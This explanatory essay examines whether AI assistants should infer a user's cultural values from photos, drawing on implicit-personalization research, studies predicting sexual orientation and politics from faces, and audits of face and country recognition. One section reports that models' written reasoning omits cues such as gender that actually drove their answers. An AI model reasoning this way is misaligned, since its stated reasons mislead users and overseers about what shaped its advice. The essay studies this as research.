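# Should AI Assistants Infer a User's Cultural Values from Visual Cues?

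## How a picture could shape an answer about values

AI assistants that accept photographs run on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. People send them pictures of meals, rashes, broken taps and rooms. These pictures usually show more than the sender wanted to discuss. A visual cue is anything in a picture that might be evidence about a person, such as a face, a head covering or a shrine in the corner. Some cues suggest a culture, and so perhaps cultural values, which are beliefs about what is important or right that are more common in one social group than in another. An assistant could guess those values from the photo and fit its answers on family, religion, morals or politics to the guess.

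This is a case of implicit personalization, which means inferring a user's background from cues the user did not offer as information and tailoring the answer to that background. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) found in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* that some researchers see it as better service and others as a source of bias or flattery.

Suppose a user sends a photo of a living room with a crucifix and a framed print of the Virgin Mary above the sofa. The user's mother is getting unsteady on her feet, and the user asks how to rearrange the room for her. The assistant suggests taking up the rug and moving the coffee table. The user then asks whether she should move in with them or go to a care home.

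The room itself mostly settles the first question. The second is a value-laden question, one whose good answer depends partly on what the asker cares about. *You will take care of me when I am old*, an analysis of European survey data, gives a society's values and norms a crucial role in whether families provide care themselves. The user has said nothing about religion or duty, but the photo is still in the conversation. It could change the second answer in five steps:

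1. Describing the image. It shows a crucifix, a religious print, a low sofa and a loose rug.
2. Assigning the user to a group. The user is Catholic, and perhaps Polish or Filipino, depending on what else is in the room.
3. Estimating the group's values. Catholics, or Catholics from that country, tend to think that children should look after their parents at home.
4. Assigning those values to the user. This person thinks so too.
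5. Altering the answer. The reply dwells on how to make moving in work, and the care home shrinks to a last resort.

Each step can fail on its own. The flat may be the mother's, or the crucifix may belong to a spouse. The belief about Catholics may be a stereotype that no survey supports, or true on average but false of this user. If steps two, three and four each held 90% of the time, independently of one another, all three would hold only about 73% of the time. Even a correct guess about values doesn't settle what to advise, since someone who feels a strong duty to care for a parent may be asking because they can no longer manage it.

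The steps list what would have to be true for the altered answer to suit the user. A model need not compute all of them, or compute them in that order.

### A causal test, for text and then for images

Jin and colleagues gave implicit personalization a causal definition. A user's input x has a meaning, and it may also carry hints of a background b. Both can affect the response y. Their example is the question of what color a football is. The spelling "color" suggests an American, whose football is brown, while "colour" suggests a British user, whose football is usually black and white. The path of interest runs x → b → y: the input leads to an inferred background, and the background changes the response. The effect exists if there are at least two backgrounds, b₀ and b₁, for which

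P(y | do(b₀)) ≠ P(y | do(b₁)).

Here do(b₀) means that an experimenter sets the background to b₀ instead of observing users who already have it. This matters because real Catholics and atheists may ask different questions, which would produce different answers even without personalization. The formula compares distributions of responses because a model can answer the same prompt in several ways.

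In practice the inferred background sits somewhere inside the model, where Jin and colleagues had no means of setting it. They used what they call indirect intervention: write a question in one group's style, rewrite it in another's while keeping the meaning, and collect both responses. After many such pairs, a statistical test shows whether the paired responses are less alike than a threshold fixed in advance. (The test detects the behavior and leaves open whether it is acceptable, for which they propose separate moral questions.)

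For images, the input x becomes a photo plus a question. An experimenter keeps the sofa, the rug and the wording about the care home, and changes only the wall, so that one version has the crucifix and the other a landscape painting. If the advice differs systematically between the two, the visual cue has altered it. Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, worked with image sets of this kind, which show the same person in different religious, national and economic settings. Varying the setting makes sense because, as they point out, nobody can reliably determine culture from physical appearance alone. Their prompts asked models for the values of the person in the picture. This tests value attribution, which means stating that a particular person holds particular values, but it doesn't test the fifth step, where advice to a user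 changes.

Changing a picture is harder to control than changing a spelling, because the editing software can leave traces that themselves affect the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a control for this. The experimenters removed one object from each of 500 images, and separately ran the same images through the same editor with instructions to change nothing. When the model answered without reasoning in writing first, its top answer changed for 9.4% of images after a removal and for 3.6% after the empty edit. When it did reason in writing first, the figures were 13.8% and 8.0%. Researchers running a living-room experiment without this control could therefore mistake a good deal of editing noise for an effect of the crucifix.

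The test also can't distinguish between two ways the crucifix might affect the advice. The assistant might guess that the user is Catholic and base its advice on that, or the crucifix might simply make words like "family" and "duty" more likely, without any guess about religion. In either case, the responses to the two photos differ and the user gets the same slanted answer, but a fix that blocks guesses about religion might do nothing in the second case.

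### How an image reaches a language model

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design for vision-language models, which has three parts. A vision encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A projector, often a very small neural network, converts each list into the format the language model uses for text. The converted lists, called visual tokens, join the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the user's question in one sequence. The language model processes the whole sequence, so the text about the care home can draw on the patches that show the wall.

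The projector is trained on pictures with captions. It can be the only part that changes, which leaves the language model exactly as it was when it handled only text. A photo showing a crucifix can therefore trigger any associations the model already has between crucifixes, Catholics and the care of parents.

Krojer and colleagues tested how word-like visual tokens are by comparing them with stored representations of words from about three million image captions. For instance, a patch showing part of a tall building matched the word "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. Across 15 models, an average of 68% of visual tokens had a sensible match, according to an AI judge whose verdicts agreed substantially with human ones. So a crucifix on a wall probably reaches the language model as something close to the word "crucifix" in context.

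A model can make a guess about the user without stating it, because it computes with long lists of numbers, called activations, and puts only its output into words. The best evidence that such guesses exist comes from text-only models. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated users who mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically linked to a group but never named the group. Simple classifiers trained on the activations of three models could often identify the gender or race the model had presumed.

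A classifier may detect a model's guess about a user even if the guess doesn't affect the model's answers. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested for a causal link. They ran pairs of conversations, one with cues to race, gender or age and one without, and measured the difference in the model's activations. In the strongest case, the size of this difference correlated at 0.87 with how far the model's movie recommendations shifted. The correlation was weak where the recommendations barely changed. Removing the corresponding direction from the activations suppressed the shift, though how selectively it did so varied by model and attribute. The result shows that an unstated guess can steer an answer, but the study used open models of modest size and asked about movies, so it doesn't show that such a guess steers advice about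 care homes.

Experiments with images give little reason to expect that the reasoning many models write out before they answer would reveal the guess. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) had models judge whether celebrities in photos were blond, a task in which gender works as a shortcut because more of the women are blond. Many models mentioned gender in their reasoning, but none gave it as a reason for the judgment. In a parallel task with birds, all of them openly cited the background of land or water. The researchers suspect that models leave out cues that would seem unreasonable as grounds, but say they have no theory of why. If they are right, a user's apparent religion is the sort of cue models would leave out.

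The object-removal experiments support the same conclusion. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, written reasoning sometimes omitted an object whose removal changed the answer probabilities a lot, and mentioned objects that had little effect. Across eight models, the correlation between an object's effect and whether the reasoning mentioned it averaged 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other, where 0 would mean no relation.

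### Three ways to measure values

To check a guess about a group's values, researchers need measurements of what people value. Three instruments supply most of those that matter here.

In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) distinguishes ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle in which neighboring values are compatible and opposite values conflict. Tradition, which means respecting and accepting the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion, conflicts with self-direction, which means independent thought and action. In some of his questionnaires, respondents read descriptions of a person and say how similar they are to that person. One item for conformity reads "It is important to her never to annoy anyone." The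 care-home question can bring several of these values into conflict, and benevolence, which is concern for the welfare of people close to you, could favor either choice.

The World Values Survey is a repeated international survey of beliefs and values whose seventh wave covers 66 countries. One item, quoted in *Family policy from a global perspective*, is very close to the example. Respondents rate their agreement, on a five-point scale, with the statement "Adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents." IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), a catalog entry for the 2017–2018 German data, lists 1,528 respondents. Of these, 730 agreed or agreed strongly, 553 disagreed or disagreed strongly, and 230 neither agreed nor disagreed. These are raw counts, not estimates for the whole population. Knowing only that a user is German would therefore reveal very little about that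 user's view.

Researchers can also use the survey to test models. In *Beyond Words*, Yadav, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed models pictures typical of a country, told them to guess where each picture came from, and asked them survey questions. They then compared the models' answers with those of people in that country. The researchers explicitly asked for a cultural guess, whereas nobody has asked for one in the living-room case.

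Moral Foundations Theory, the third instrument, sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. Howard and colleagues use the version with six: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty. Authority covers respect for tradition, leadership and social order. A reply urging the user to honor a parent's wishes because she is the parent would appeal to authority, while one about her risk of falling would appeal to care.

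The instruments aren't interchangeable. Howard and colleagues had three AI models assign World Values Survey items to the six moral foundations, then compared the resulting country scores with those from a dedicated moral foundations questionnaire in 15 countries. The two sets of scores agreed closely on authority, loyalty and purity, but on the other foundations they matched weakly or even ran in opposite directions. The way the models assigned the items may explain the mismatch. Still, whether a model appears to misjudge how much a country values care depends heavily on which instrument is used for comparison.

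### What value inference is not

An assistant can do many things with a photo that look like value inference but involve no guess about values. The simplest is describing what the user asked about. If the user wants the mother's armchair to face the crucifix, the assistant has to recognize a crucifix. In *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) borrow a useful scale from the art historian Erwin Panofsky, who separated describing a picture's basic visual elements, recognizing familiar symbols in it, and interpreting the worldview behind them. For the living-room wall, the three levels would be a figure on two crossed pieces of wood, a crucifix, and a form of Catholic devotion. Even the third level interprets only the wall, and saying that the user shares the devotion is an additional claim.

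Some facts depend on where the user lives, such as which care benefits exist, what the law requires of children, and when the public holidays fall. An assistant that guesses the country from a wall socket and explains the local rules is engaged in implicit personalization, as in the football example, and its guess may be wrong. But the assistant can look up the rules for a given place, whereas two neighbors who live under the same rules can disagree about what children owe their parents. Jin and colleagues separated facts from opinions in their test set, where half the questions were factual, such as what the national flag is, and half asked for opinions, such as whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable.

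Finally, the user may have stated an identity. A user who writes "We're Catholic, and we'd like to know what the Church teaches about this" has offered that information on purpose, and using it is part of answering the question. If the user says only "we're Catholic," the assistant can skip the guess in the second step, but it would still have to estimate what Catholics think about care homes and assume that this user agrees. Models also don't always retain a stated identity. In a study by Neplenbroek and colleagues, simulated users named their own group and then brought up interests stereotypically linked to another, and the activations of all three models sometimes pointed to the wrong gender. In one example, a user said he was a man and then discussed clothing design, and the model's activations indicated a woman.

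## What faces, clothes and rooms reveal about a stranger

In the care-home example, the assistant takes the crucifix in the photo as a sign that the user is Catholic, and from that infers a belief in family care. People often form an impression of a stranger directly from a bookshelf or haircut, without first assigning the person to a group. For decades, psychologists have compared such impressions with what the strangers and their friends report. These comparisons also matter for AI, because if a photo of a room holds little information about what its occupant cares about, even a model that recognizes every object in it can't infer much.

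### The lens model

Many of these psychologists use the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in the mid-twentieth century. It relates a trait that nobody can see directly, such as religiosity, to the visible cues that may go with it and to a judge's estimate of the trait. A cue's validity is its correlation with the trait, and its utilization is its correlation with the judge's estimates. Accuracy is the correlation between the estimates and the trait. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.) A cue improves accuracy only if it is valid and the judge uses it.

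The crucifix can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose a researcher visits 100 living rooms, each with one occupant, and asks every occupant whether they are religious:

| | Religious | Not religious |
|---|---|---|
| Crucifix on the wall | 15 | 5 |
| No crucifix | 25 | 55 |

For two yes-or-no variables like these, the correlation is

(15 × 55 − 5 × 25) / √(20 × 80 × 40 × 60) ≈ 0.36.

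A judge who answers "religious" whenever she sees a crucifix, and never otherwise, uses the cue fully, so her accuracy is the same as the cue's validity, 0.36. She is right about 70 of the rooms, compared with the 60 she would get by answering "not religious" every time. If tidiness has nothing to do with religion in these homes, a judge who overlooks the crucifix and goes by tidiness has an accuracy of zero, though he may feel just as sure of himself. When the crucifix is the only thing that connects a judge's estimates with the trait, accuracy is validity times utilization, so a utilization of 0.5 gives an accuracy of 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18.

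In the table, a crucifix is more informative when it is present than when it is absent. Three quarters of the people who have one are religious, but most of the religious people don't have one. The figure of 0.36 also applies only to these 100 homes and this one trait. In a village where every living room has a crucifix, it would not help distinguish religious people from others. And even where a crucifix might indicate fairly well whether someone prays, it might be a poor guide to whether they think an ageing parent should move in, which is what the assistant would need to know.

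### Strangers judging photos and rooms

Naumann and colleagues (2009), in *Personality judgments based on physical appearance*, asked observers to rate ten traits of people they knew only from full-body photographs. The researchers then compared the ratings with the people's own reports and those of their peers. In one set of photos, people posed and looked however they liked, and the observers judged almost all of the traits accurately. In the other set, the researchers constrained posture and expression. Accuracy then survived for only three traits: extraversion, self-esteem and religiosity. (In this kind of research, "accurate" means that the ratings track the reports better than chance would allow, which can fall well short of being right about most people.)

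Of those three, religiosity comes closest to a value in the sense that matters here. With pose and expression constrained, the observers must have relied mainly on cues like clothes, hair, jewelry or build. The study's lens analysis supports this, since static cues such as clothing style were informative. Expression and posture were also informative when people could vary them. But the participants were young people in Texas, and the cues that mark them as religious may mean something else, or nothing, on someone in Warsaw or Manila.

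*A room with a cue* (Gosling, Ko and colleagues, 2002) is the classic study of rooms. Observers saw only an office or a bedroom and rated the personality of its occupant. The researchers compared those ratings with self-reports, reports from people who knew the occupant, and the physical features of the room. Independent observers formed similar impressions of the same room, and those impressions had some accuracy. The accuracy matters because observers can agree and still be wrong, for example if they share a mistaken belief about what a messy desk means. Stereotypes about sex and race accounted for part of both the agreement and the accuracy, so observers were partly guessing what sort of person lived there and reasoning from that.

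Most bedrooms and offices in such research belong to one person, but living rooms are usually shared, which is a problem for the care-home example. *Expression of personality and relationship quality in couples' homes* examined what an observer can learn from a shared space, after earlier work had concentrated on spaces with a single occupant. If a couple's living room contains a crucifix and a shelf of books on atheism, a photo doesn't show which belongs to the person typing the question.

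Few researchers have tested whether observers can judge values as opposed to personality. Segal-Caspi, Roccas and Sagiv did so in a 2012 experiment, which the Association for Psychological Science summarized in *Calling Miss Congeniality*. Their 118 participants were university students. Some, all women, filled in questionnaires about their traits and values, and the researchers then filmed them entering a room, walking around a table, reading a weather forecast and leaving. Each of the other students watched one woman's video and rated her traits, her values and finally her attractiveness.

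Judges who found a woman attractive also rated her as more extraverted, more open to experience and more conscientious. Of the ten types of values, they linked only achievement to attractiveness. The women's own answers showed nearly the reverse pattern. Attractiveness was unrelated to the traits they reported but related to their values: the more attractive women put more weight on conformity and self-promotion. In Brunswik's terms, the judges used attractiveness where it had no validity and mostly neglected it where it had some. (Achievement is arguably a form of self-promotion, so that one guess may have been partly right.)

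The experiment was small. Each judge saw a different woman, so there were at most 59 pairs, and with 59 pairs a correlation has to reach about 0.26 before researchers would normally distinguish it from chance. The failure to find a link between looks and personality is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The mismatch is still a useful warning, because it concerns values and because the judges saw a video, which gives more information than a photo.

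A more recent and much larger study suggests that a few minutes of conversation change most of the impressions people form from a face. In *Do Social Judgements Made From Facial Photographs Predict Those Made In-Person?*, Lee, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a speed-dating event at an Australian university, where nearly 700 students rated one another on 11 traits after talking for three minutes. Other people rated the students on the same traits from passport-style photos. The photo ratings explained 11% of the variation in the in-person ratings for attractiveness, 9% for athleticism and at most 3% for each of the other traits. Photo ratings of kindness, probably the trait closest to a value, did not significantly predict the in-person ratings for either sex.

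Lee and colleagues note that they tested whether two kinds of impression agreed, not whether either was correct. But if personality were plainly visible in a face, the people who saw the photo and the people who had the conversation should have agreed more often. Different raters made the two sets of judgments, which adds noise, and speed daters may look for different things than people rating photos for course credit.

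Nearly all of this evidence comes from students, most of them at Western universities, and nearly all of it concerns personality. Correctly judging from a photo that someone is outgoing has little bearing on whether that person's mother should go into a care home.

### Algorithms that predict orientation and politics from faces

Michal Kosinski, a researcher at Stanford University, has argued in a series of disputed studies that computers can find cues that human judges miss. The most controversial study, published by Yilun Wang and Kosinski in 2018, used 35,326 photos from public profiles on an American dating site. Facial recognition software converts a face into a list of numbers so that it can match different photos of the same person. Wang and Kosinski found that these numbers differed, on average, between gay and straight people.

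Given one photo each of two men, one gay and one straight, a classifier correctly identified the gay man 81% of the time. For women, it was right 71% of the time. With five photos of each person, its accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and human judges did only a little better. Everyone in the sample was white and had declared themselves either gay or straight on the site the photos came from.

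The percentages describe pairs in which exactly one person is gay. They don't show how often the classifier would be wrong in a population where most people are straight. Kosinski and Wang's *Author Note* on the study gives an example with 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a classifier that gets 91% of pairs right. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay and 53 are straight, and the other 23 gay men fall outside that group. Someone who labeled all 1,000 men straight would be right 93% of the time.

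Kosinski and Wang think this last comparison misses the point, because a random hundred men would include only seven gay men. The classifier's hundred has nearly seven times as many, and nine of its top ten are gay. They are right that this is dangerous if a government wants a list of people to persecute. But an assistant can't limit itself to the ten easiest cases, because it has to answer whichever user is asking, and it may have only one photo. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then at the single-photo figure of 81%, the top hundred would include only about 30 gay men.

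Politics is closer to values than sexual orientation is, and studies of it have used larger samples. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) used profile pictures of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, cropped tightly around the face. Most came from a dating site and the rest from Facebook. Given one liberal and one conservative, the algorithm correctly identified which was which 72% of the time, compared with about 55% for human judges in earlier research and 66% for predictions from a 100-item personality questionnaire.

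Demographics explain some of this accuracy, since older people, men and white people in the United States are more likely to be conservative, and a face indicates all three fairly well. But when Kosinski compared only people of the same age, gender and ethnicity, the algorithm's accuracy fell only slightly, to 69% of pairs.

With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and the same assumption about bell curves, 72% amounts to classifying about 66 people in 100 correctly. But many people are neither liberal nor conservative. On the dating site, about half of the users called themselves centrist, libertarian, green or something else, or said they didn't know. Kosinski left them out, which is reasonable for testing whether liberal and conservative faces differ. An assistant that sorted all its users into liberals and conservatives would misclassify everyone in this group.

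An independent group got a weaker result in Denmark. Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, trained a neural network on photos of 3,323 people and predicted their ideology with 61% accuracy for both men and women. The predictions correlated with whether people looked happy or neutral and, among women, with attractiveness.

### What the algorithms may be picking up

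Most of the argument since then has been about why the predictions work. Wang and Kosinski thought that face shape played a large part. They reported that gay men tended to have narrower jaws and longer noses than straight men, and lesbians larger jaws than straight women, and they linked these differences to a theory about hormones before birth. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell suspected that the algorithm was instead picking up makeup, glasses, beards and the angle at which people hold the camera.

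To test this, they asked 8,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 77 yes-or-no questions. They then used a simple rule to guess which of two women was a lesbian. If only one wore eyeshadow, they guessed she was straight, and otherwise they flipped a coin. The rule was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about things like hair length, lipstick and working outdoors, raised accuracy to 70%, compared with 71% for the facial recognition software. They gave no such comparison for men, for whom the software had scored 81%.

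Straight men's faces were darker in the composite images, and Wang and Kosinski mentioned that testosterone affects skin color. Sun exposure is another possible explanation, since straight men in the same survey were 29% more likely to work outdoors.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also argued that the camera could explain the apparent differences in face shape. A selfie taken from slightly below enlarges the chin and shrinks the forehead, and they thought straight men tend to take selfies that way. The software is meant to recognize the same person from any angle, so it should ignore these effects, but it doesn't do so completely. A researcher working with the same software could tell from its output whether a face was smiling or neutral 92% of the time, and made no errors in identifying which of 576 faces were turned to the right.

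Kosinski and Wang had responded to this kind of objection by saying that their classifier did about as well on Facebook pictures as on dating profiles. The critics answered that people choose which pictures to post on both. They cited an older experiment in which human judges identified gay men with about 58% accuracy from pictures the men had posted themselves, but only 52% from pictures friends had posted.

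Later evidence doesn't clearly favor either side. Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) repeated the work on sexual orientation with dating photos that were not limited to one race or country, and again the models did better than people. The models could even make predictions from photos so blurred that little remained except the main colors of the face and the background, so those predictions can't have depended on the shape of jaws and noses. On the other hand, Leuner found no correlation between head pose and sexual orientation, and the predictions still worked after controlling for facial hair and glasses, which counts against some of the cues the critics had in mind.

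Kosinski tested how well several of these cues predict politics. Head orientation alone distinguished liberals from conservatives in 58% of pairs, with liberals facing the camera more directly. Facial expression did so in 57%, and facial hair and glasses were barely better than chance. All the cues combined reached only 59%, compared with 73% for the full algorithm in the same Facebook sample. He acknowledged that a wider and better-measured set of transient features might fully explain the algorithm's accuracy.

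To rule out self-presentation, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (*Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images*, 2023) took standardized photos of 591 people recruited at a private American university. Participants wore a black T-shirt, removed all jewelry and makeup, and shaved any facial hair. They pulled back their hair and sat upright with relaxed faces. A model trained on these photos predicted participants' scores on a liberal-to-conservative scale with a correlation of 0.22, after the researchers controlled for age, gender and ethnicity.

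Kosinski and colleagues compare this with how well job interviews predict performance at work, for which they cite a correlation of 0.20. Guessing the average score for every participant would give a typical error of 1 on the scale the researchers used. The face model reduced that to 0.976, an improvement of 2.4%. Age, gender and ethnicity without any face data predicted politics about equally well, with a correlation of 0.23, and almost all of that came from gender. Combining them with the face model raised the correlation to 0.31.

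According to the paper's abstract, human raters did as well as the algorithm, with a correlation of 0.21, but this is generous. A single rater's guesses had a correlation of 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Averaging several raters' guesses helped, but the 0.21 required 11 raters, and only 145 of the faces had that many. With 12 raters the correlation was 0.16, and with 13 it was 0.02. The researchers attribute the decline to the shrinking number of faces, which is fair, but the small number of faces also made the 0.21 unstable.

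The researchers' best evidence that the model had learned something general is that it transferred to other people. In official portraits of 3,401 politicians, its predictions had a correlation of 0.13 with party (0.15 in the United States and Canada, 0.08 in the United Kingdom). Quirks of one photo studio would be unlikely to carry over to parliamentary portraits. But the researchers acknowledge that politicians are an awkward test, because conservative voters may simply prefer candidates with a certain kind of face.

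So it seems likely that even a scrubbed, expressionless face carries a little information about politics, at least among young and mostly liberal Americans. The nature of that information is still in dispute. The only measurable difference the researchers found was that conservatives had slightly larger lower faces, with a correlation of 0.14, and they admit that small differences in head position may have played some role. Covering parts of the photos showed that the model relied partly on the eyebrows, which people pluck and shape in ways that wiping the face doesn't undo.

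Even a stable facial feature needn't be innate. Kosinski and colleagues suggest several ways faces and opinions could become linked. People may treat those with large jaws as dominant until they become so, genes may affect both faces and opinions, or habits such as diet, smoking and time in the sun may gradually change a face. Their experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations. The most needed evidence is an independent replication using photos taken under the same conditions, and none appears to have been done.

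Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object to the whole approach. They argue that such studies pursue precision by removing the context of something inherently social. People dress, groom and decorate partly so that others will recognize them. An experiment that removes all of this may measure quite precisely something that matters little when people judge each other. The objection doesn't invalidate the correlation of 0.22, but it suggests looking at how a cue came to be there.

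### Signals, by-products and bodies

Some cues are deliberate signals. People wear a cross or a campaign badge, or hang a crucifix where visitors will see it, at least partly so that others will draw a conclusion about them. Other cues are by-products of how someone lives, such as a tan, a worn prayer book or a pile of parish newsletters by the door. Still others are physical features the person didn't choose, such as height, skin color or jaw shape.

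A signal tends to be accurate because the sender wants it to be understood. That may be why observers could still judge religiosity in the constrained photos of Naumann and colleagues, and why strangers did better with pictures that gay men had posted themselves than with pictures posted by friends. But people outside the intended audience may miss or misread a signal, and a model trained mostly on captions from other countries is in some ways an outsider. People also exaggerate, for instance by putting the crucifix back up when their mother visits. And where the law or the family requires a headscarf, wearing one indicates more about the wearer's surroundings than about her convictions.

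By-products are harder to fake, because nobody arranged them for a viewer. But they are evidence of behavior, and inferring values from behavior is a further guess. A tan may indicate outdoor work, and straight men are somewhat more likely to work outdoors, but a tan is a poor guide to whether a man is straight. The lens model's arithmetic applies to each link. If a pile of newsletters correlates at 0.5 with going to church, and going to church correlates at 0.3 with believing that children should care for their parents at home, then the newsletters correlate at only 0.15 (0.5 × 0.3) with that belief, unless the two are connected in some other way.

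Physical features that people don't choose are the least reliable cues. In a survey by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, lesbians were about twice as likely as straight women to be taller than five foot nine. But the great majority of lesbians are not that tall, and guessing that the taller woman of a pair was the lesbian worked only 51% of the time. Guessing from eyeshadow, which women choose whether to wear, worked 63% of the time.

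The body also shows age, sex and apparent ethnicity more clearly than it shows anything else. A judge who relies on the body is therefore likely to reason from groups, and can err by placing the person in the wrong group or by holding false beliefs about the right one. In the controlled photos, gender alone predicted politics about as well as everything the algorithm found in the face beyond demographics.

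These kinds of cue overlap. A smile can be a signal or a habit, and the angle of a selfie is a bit of both. Often the photo doesn't show which kind a cue is. The crucifix above the sofa is a signal if the user hung it there, but it's a by-product of something other than the user's beliefs if it came with the flat, or if a grandmother left it and nobody wanted to take it down.

Most of the face studies also used pictures that people had chosen to represent themselves. A photo of a living room taken to ask about a loose rug isn't meant to represent the person who took it, and it will contain more by-products of daily life, more of other people's belongings, and far more objects than a cropped face. Kosinski expects clothing and backgrounds to make political predictions more accurate, and he may well be right. But the room experiments compared observers' guesses with personality, and the face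 experiments compared them with politics or sexual orientation. None measured how well a living room predicts an occupant's views on what children owe their parents.

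## How reliably models recognize people and cultural settings

To guess a user's values from their group, an assistant first has to label what is in the picture. The label may be a person's apparent gender, age or ethnicity, or the country or religion that a scene suggests. Older software chose labels from a short fixed list, such as "male" and "female." A vision-language model can label a scene in free text, for example by describing a living room as Polish, or make the same guess without stating it.

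Researchers measure how reliable such labels are by running a model on pictures whose correct labels they already have and counting the mistakes. They also count errors separately for each group, because an overall average can hide poor results for a small group. If a system labels one group perfectly but is always wrong about a second group that makes up 5% of the test, its average accuracy is still 95%. The best-known example of counting errors by group is a 2018 audit of face software.

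### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that labeled faces in photos as male or female. None of the companies had published accuracy figures on existing tests of this task in its documentation.

The test photos were official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru called the first three types "lighter" and the last three "darker," and calculated the percentage of people each system mislabeled:

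| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The last column depends on who happens to be in the test. IBM's 12.1% is the average of its four group rates, weighted by each group's share of the portraits:

0.213 × 34.7 + 0.250 × 12.0 + 0.233 × 7.1 + 0.303 × 0.3 ≈ 12.1

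Buolamwini and Gebru also examined IJB-A, a US government benchmark in which darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people and lighter-skinned men 59.4%. With that mix of people and the same four error rates, IBM's overall error would have been about 5%, less than half the rate they measured.

Photo quality could have explained these results, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and included many people with lighter skin and many with darker skin. Microsoft's system made no errors there on men or lighter-skinned women, but mislabeled 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Skin color may not be the only cause. The researchers suggest that it may correlate with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training images.

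These tests date from the spring of 2017. The software they measured is now very old, so the results are more dated than the method.

### Matching identities is a different task

A gender classifier takes one photo and assigns the face to a category. Face recognition in the strict sense takes two photos and determines whether they show the same person. The software computes a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. It can make two kinds of error, neither of which requires misclassifying anyone's gender: a false match links photos of two different people, such as two sisters, and a false non-match fails to link two photos of the same person.

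The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face-matching algorithms from developers around the world. In 2019 it reported that most were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (last updated December 2025) reports false match rates for one algorithm at a fixed threshold. The rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, more than 200 times higher. Across the leading algorithms, false matches are more common for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the very young and the old, though NIST notes exceptions, and some algorithms show little difference between groups. False non-match rates vary much less between groups.

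The two errors also have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false non-matches depend heavily on the photo, for instance when poor lighting underexposes dark skin or nobody adjusts the camera for a very tall person. False matches occur even in excellent photos, so a better camera would do little to prevent them for the Nigerian women. One cause is that a group was underrepresented in the training images.

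Face matching has become much more accurate overall. In a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition*, Patrick Grother, who works on NIST's evaluations of the technology, described a test on himself (Grother, 2026). He put his 2004 portrait into a database of 12 million people, and current algorithms ranked it first when they searched with a 2014 photo of him in full profile. He still listed demographics among the caveats.

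False match rates measure errors in comparing faces to verify identity, so a rate of 1 in 72 doesn't mean that an assistant guessing users' cultures would mislabel one Nigerian woman in 72. Age estimation, which NIST tests separately, is a closer comparison because it also labels a single face. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, a trade-press article from May 2026, reports that both average errors and gaps between groups are shrinking among the newest algorithms.

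### How well vision-language models name a country

Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models*, gave six models 100 photos from each of 211 countries and territories and told them to name the country. The models included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one version of the test, the models answered freely. In another, they chose between the right country and four others picked at random, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. A third version used similar countries as the alternatives, mostly neighbors. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over the models, for a few of the countries:

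| | Free answer | Choice with similar countries | Choice with random countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 81 | 89 | 92 |
| India | 78 | 90 | 90 |
| Philippines | 44 | 75 | 86 |
| Poland | 29 | 62 | 79 |
| Central African Republic | 1 | 17 | 50 |
| Average of all 211 | 25 | 62 | 75 |

Japan had the highest score for free answers, and the Central African Republic one of the lowest. The first column is the most relevant to an assistant, because users don't supply a list of five countries that includes the right one. If the living room with the crucifix is in Poland and the photo is typical of those in the test, a model like these would name the country correctly less than a third of the time.

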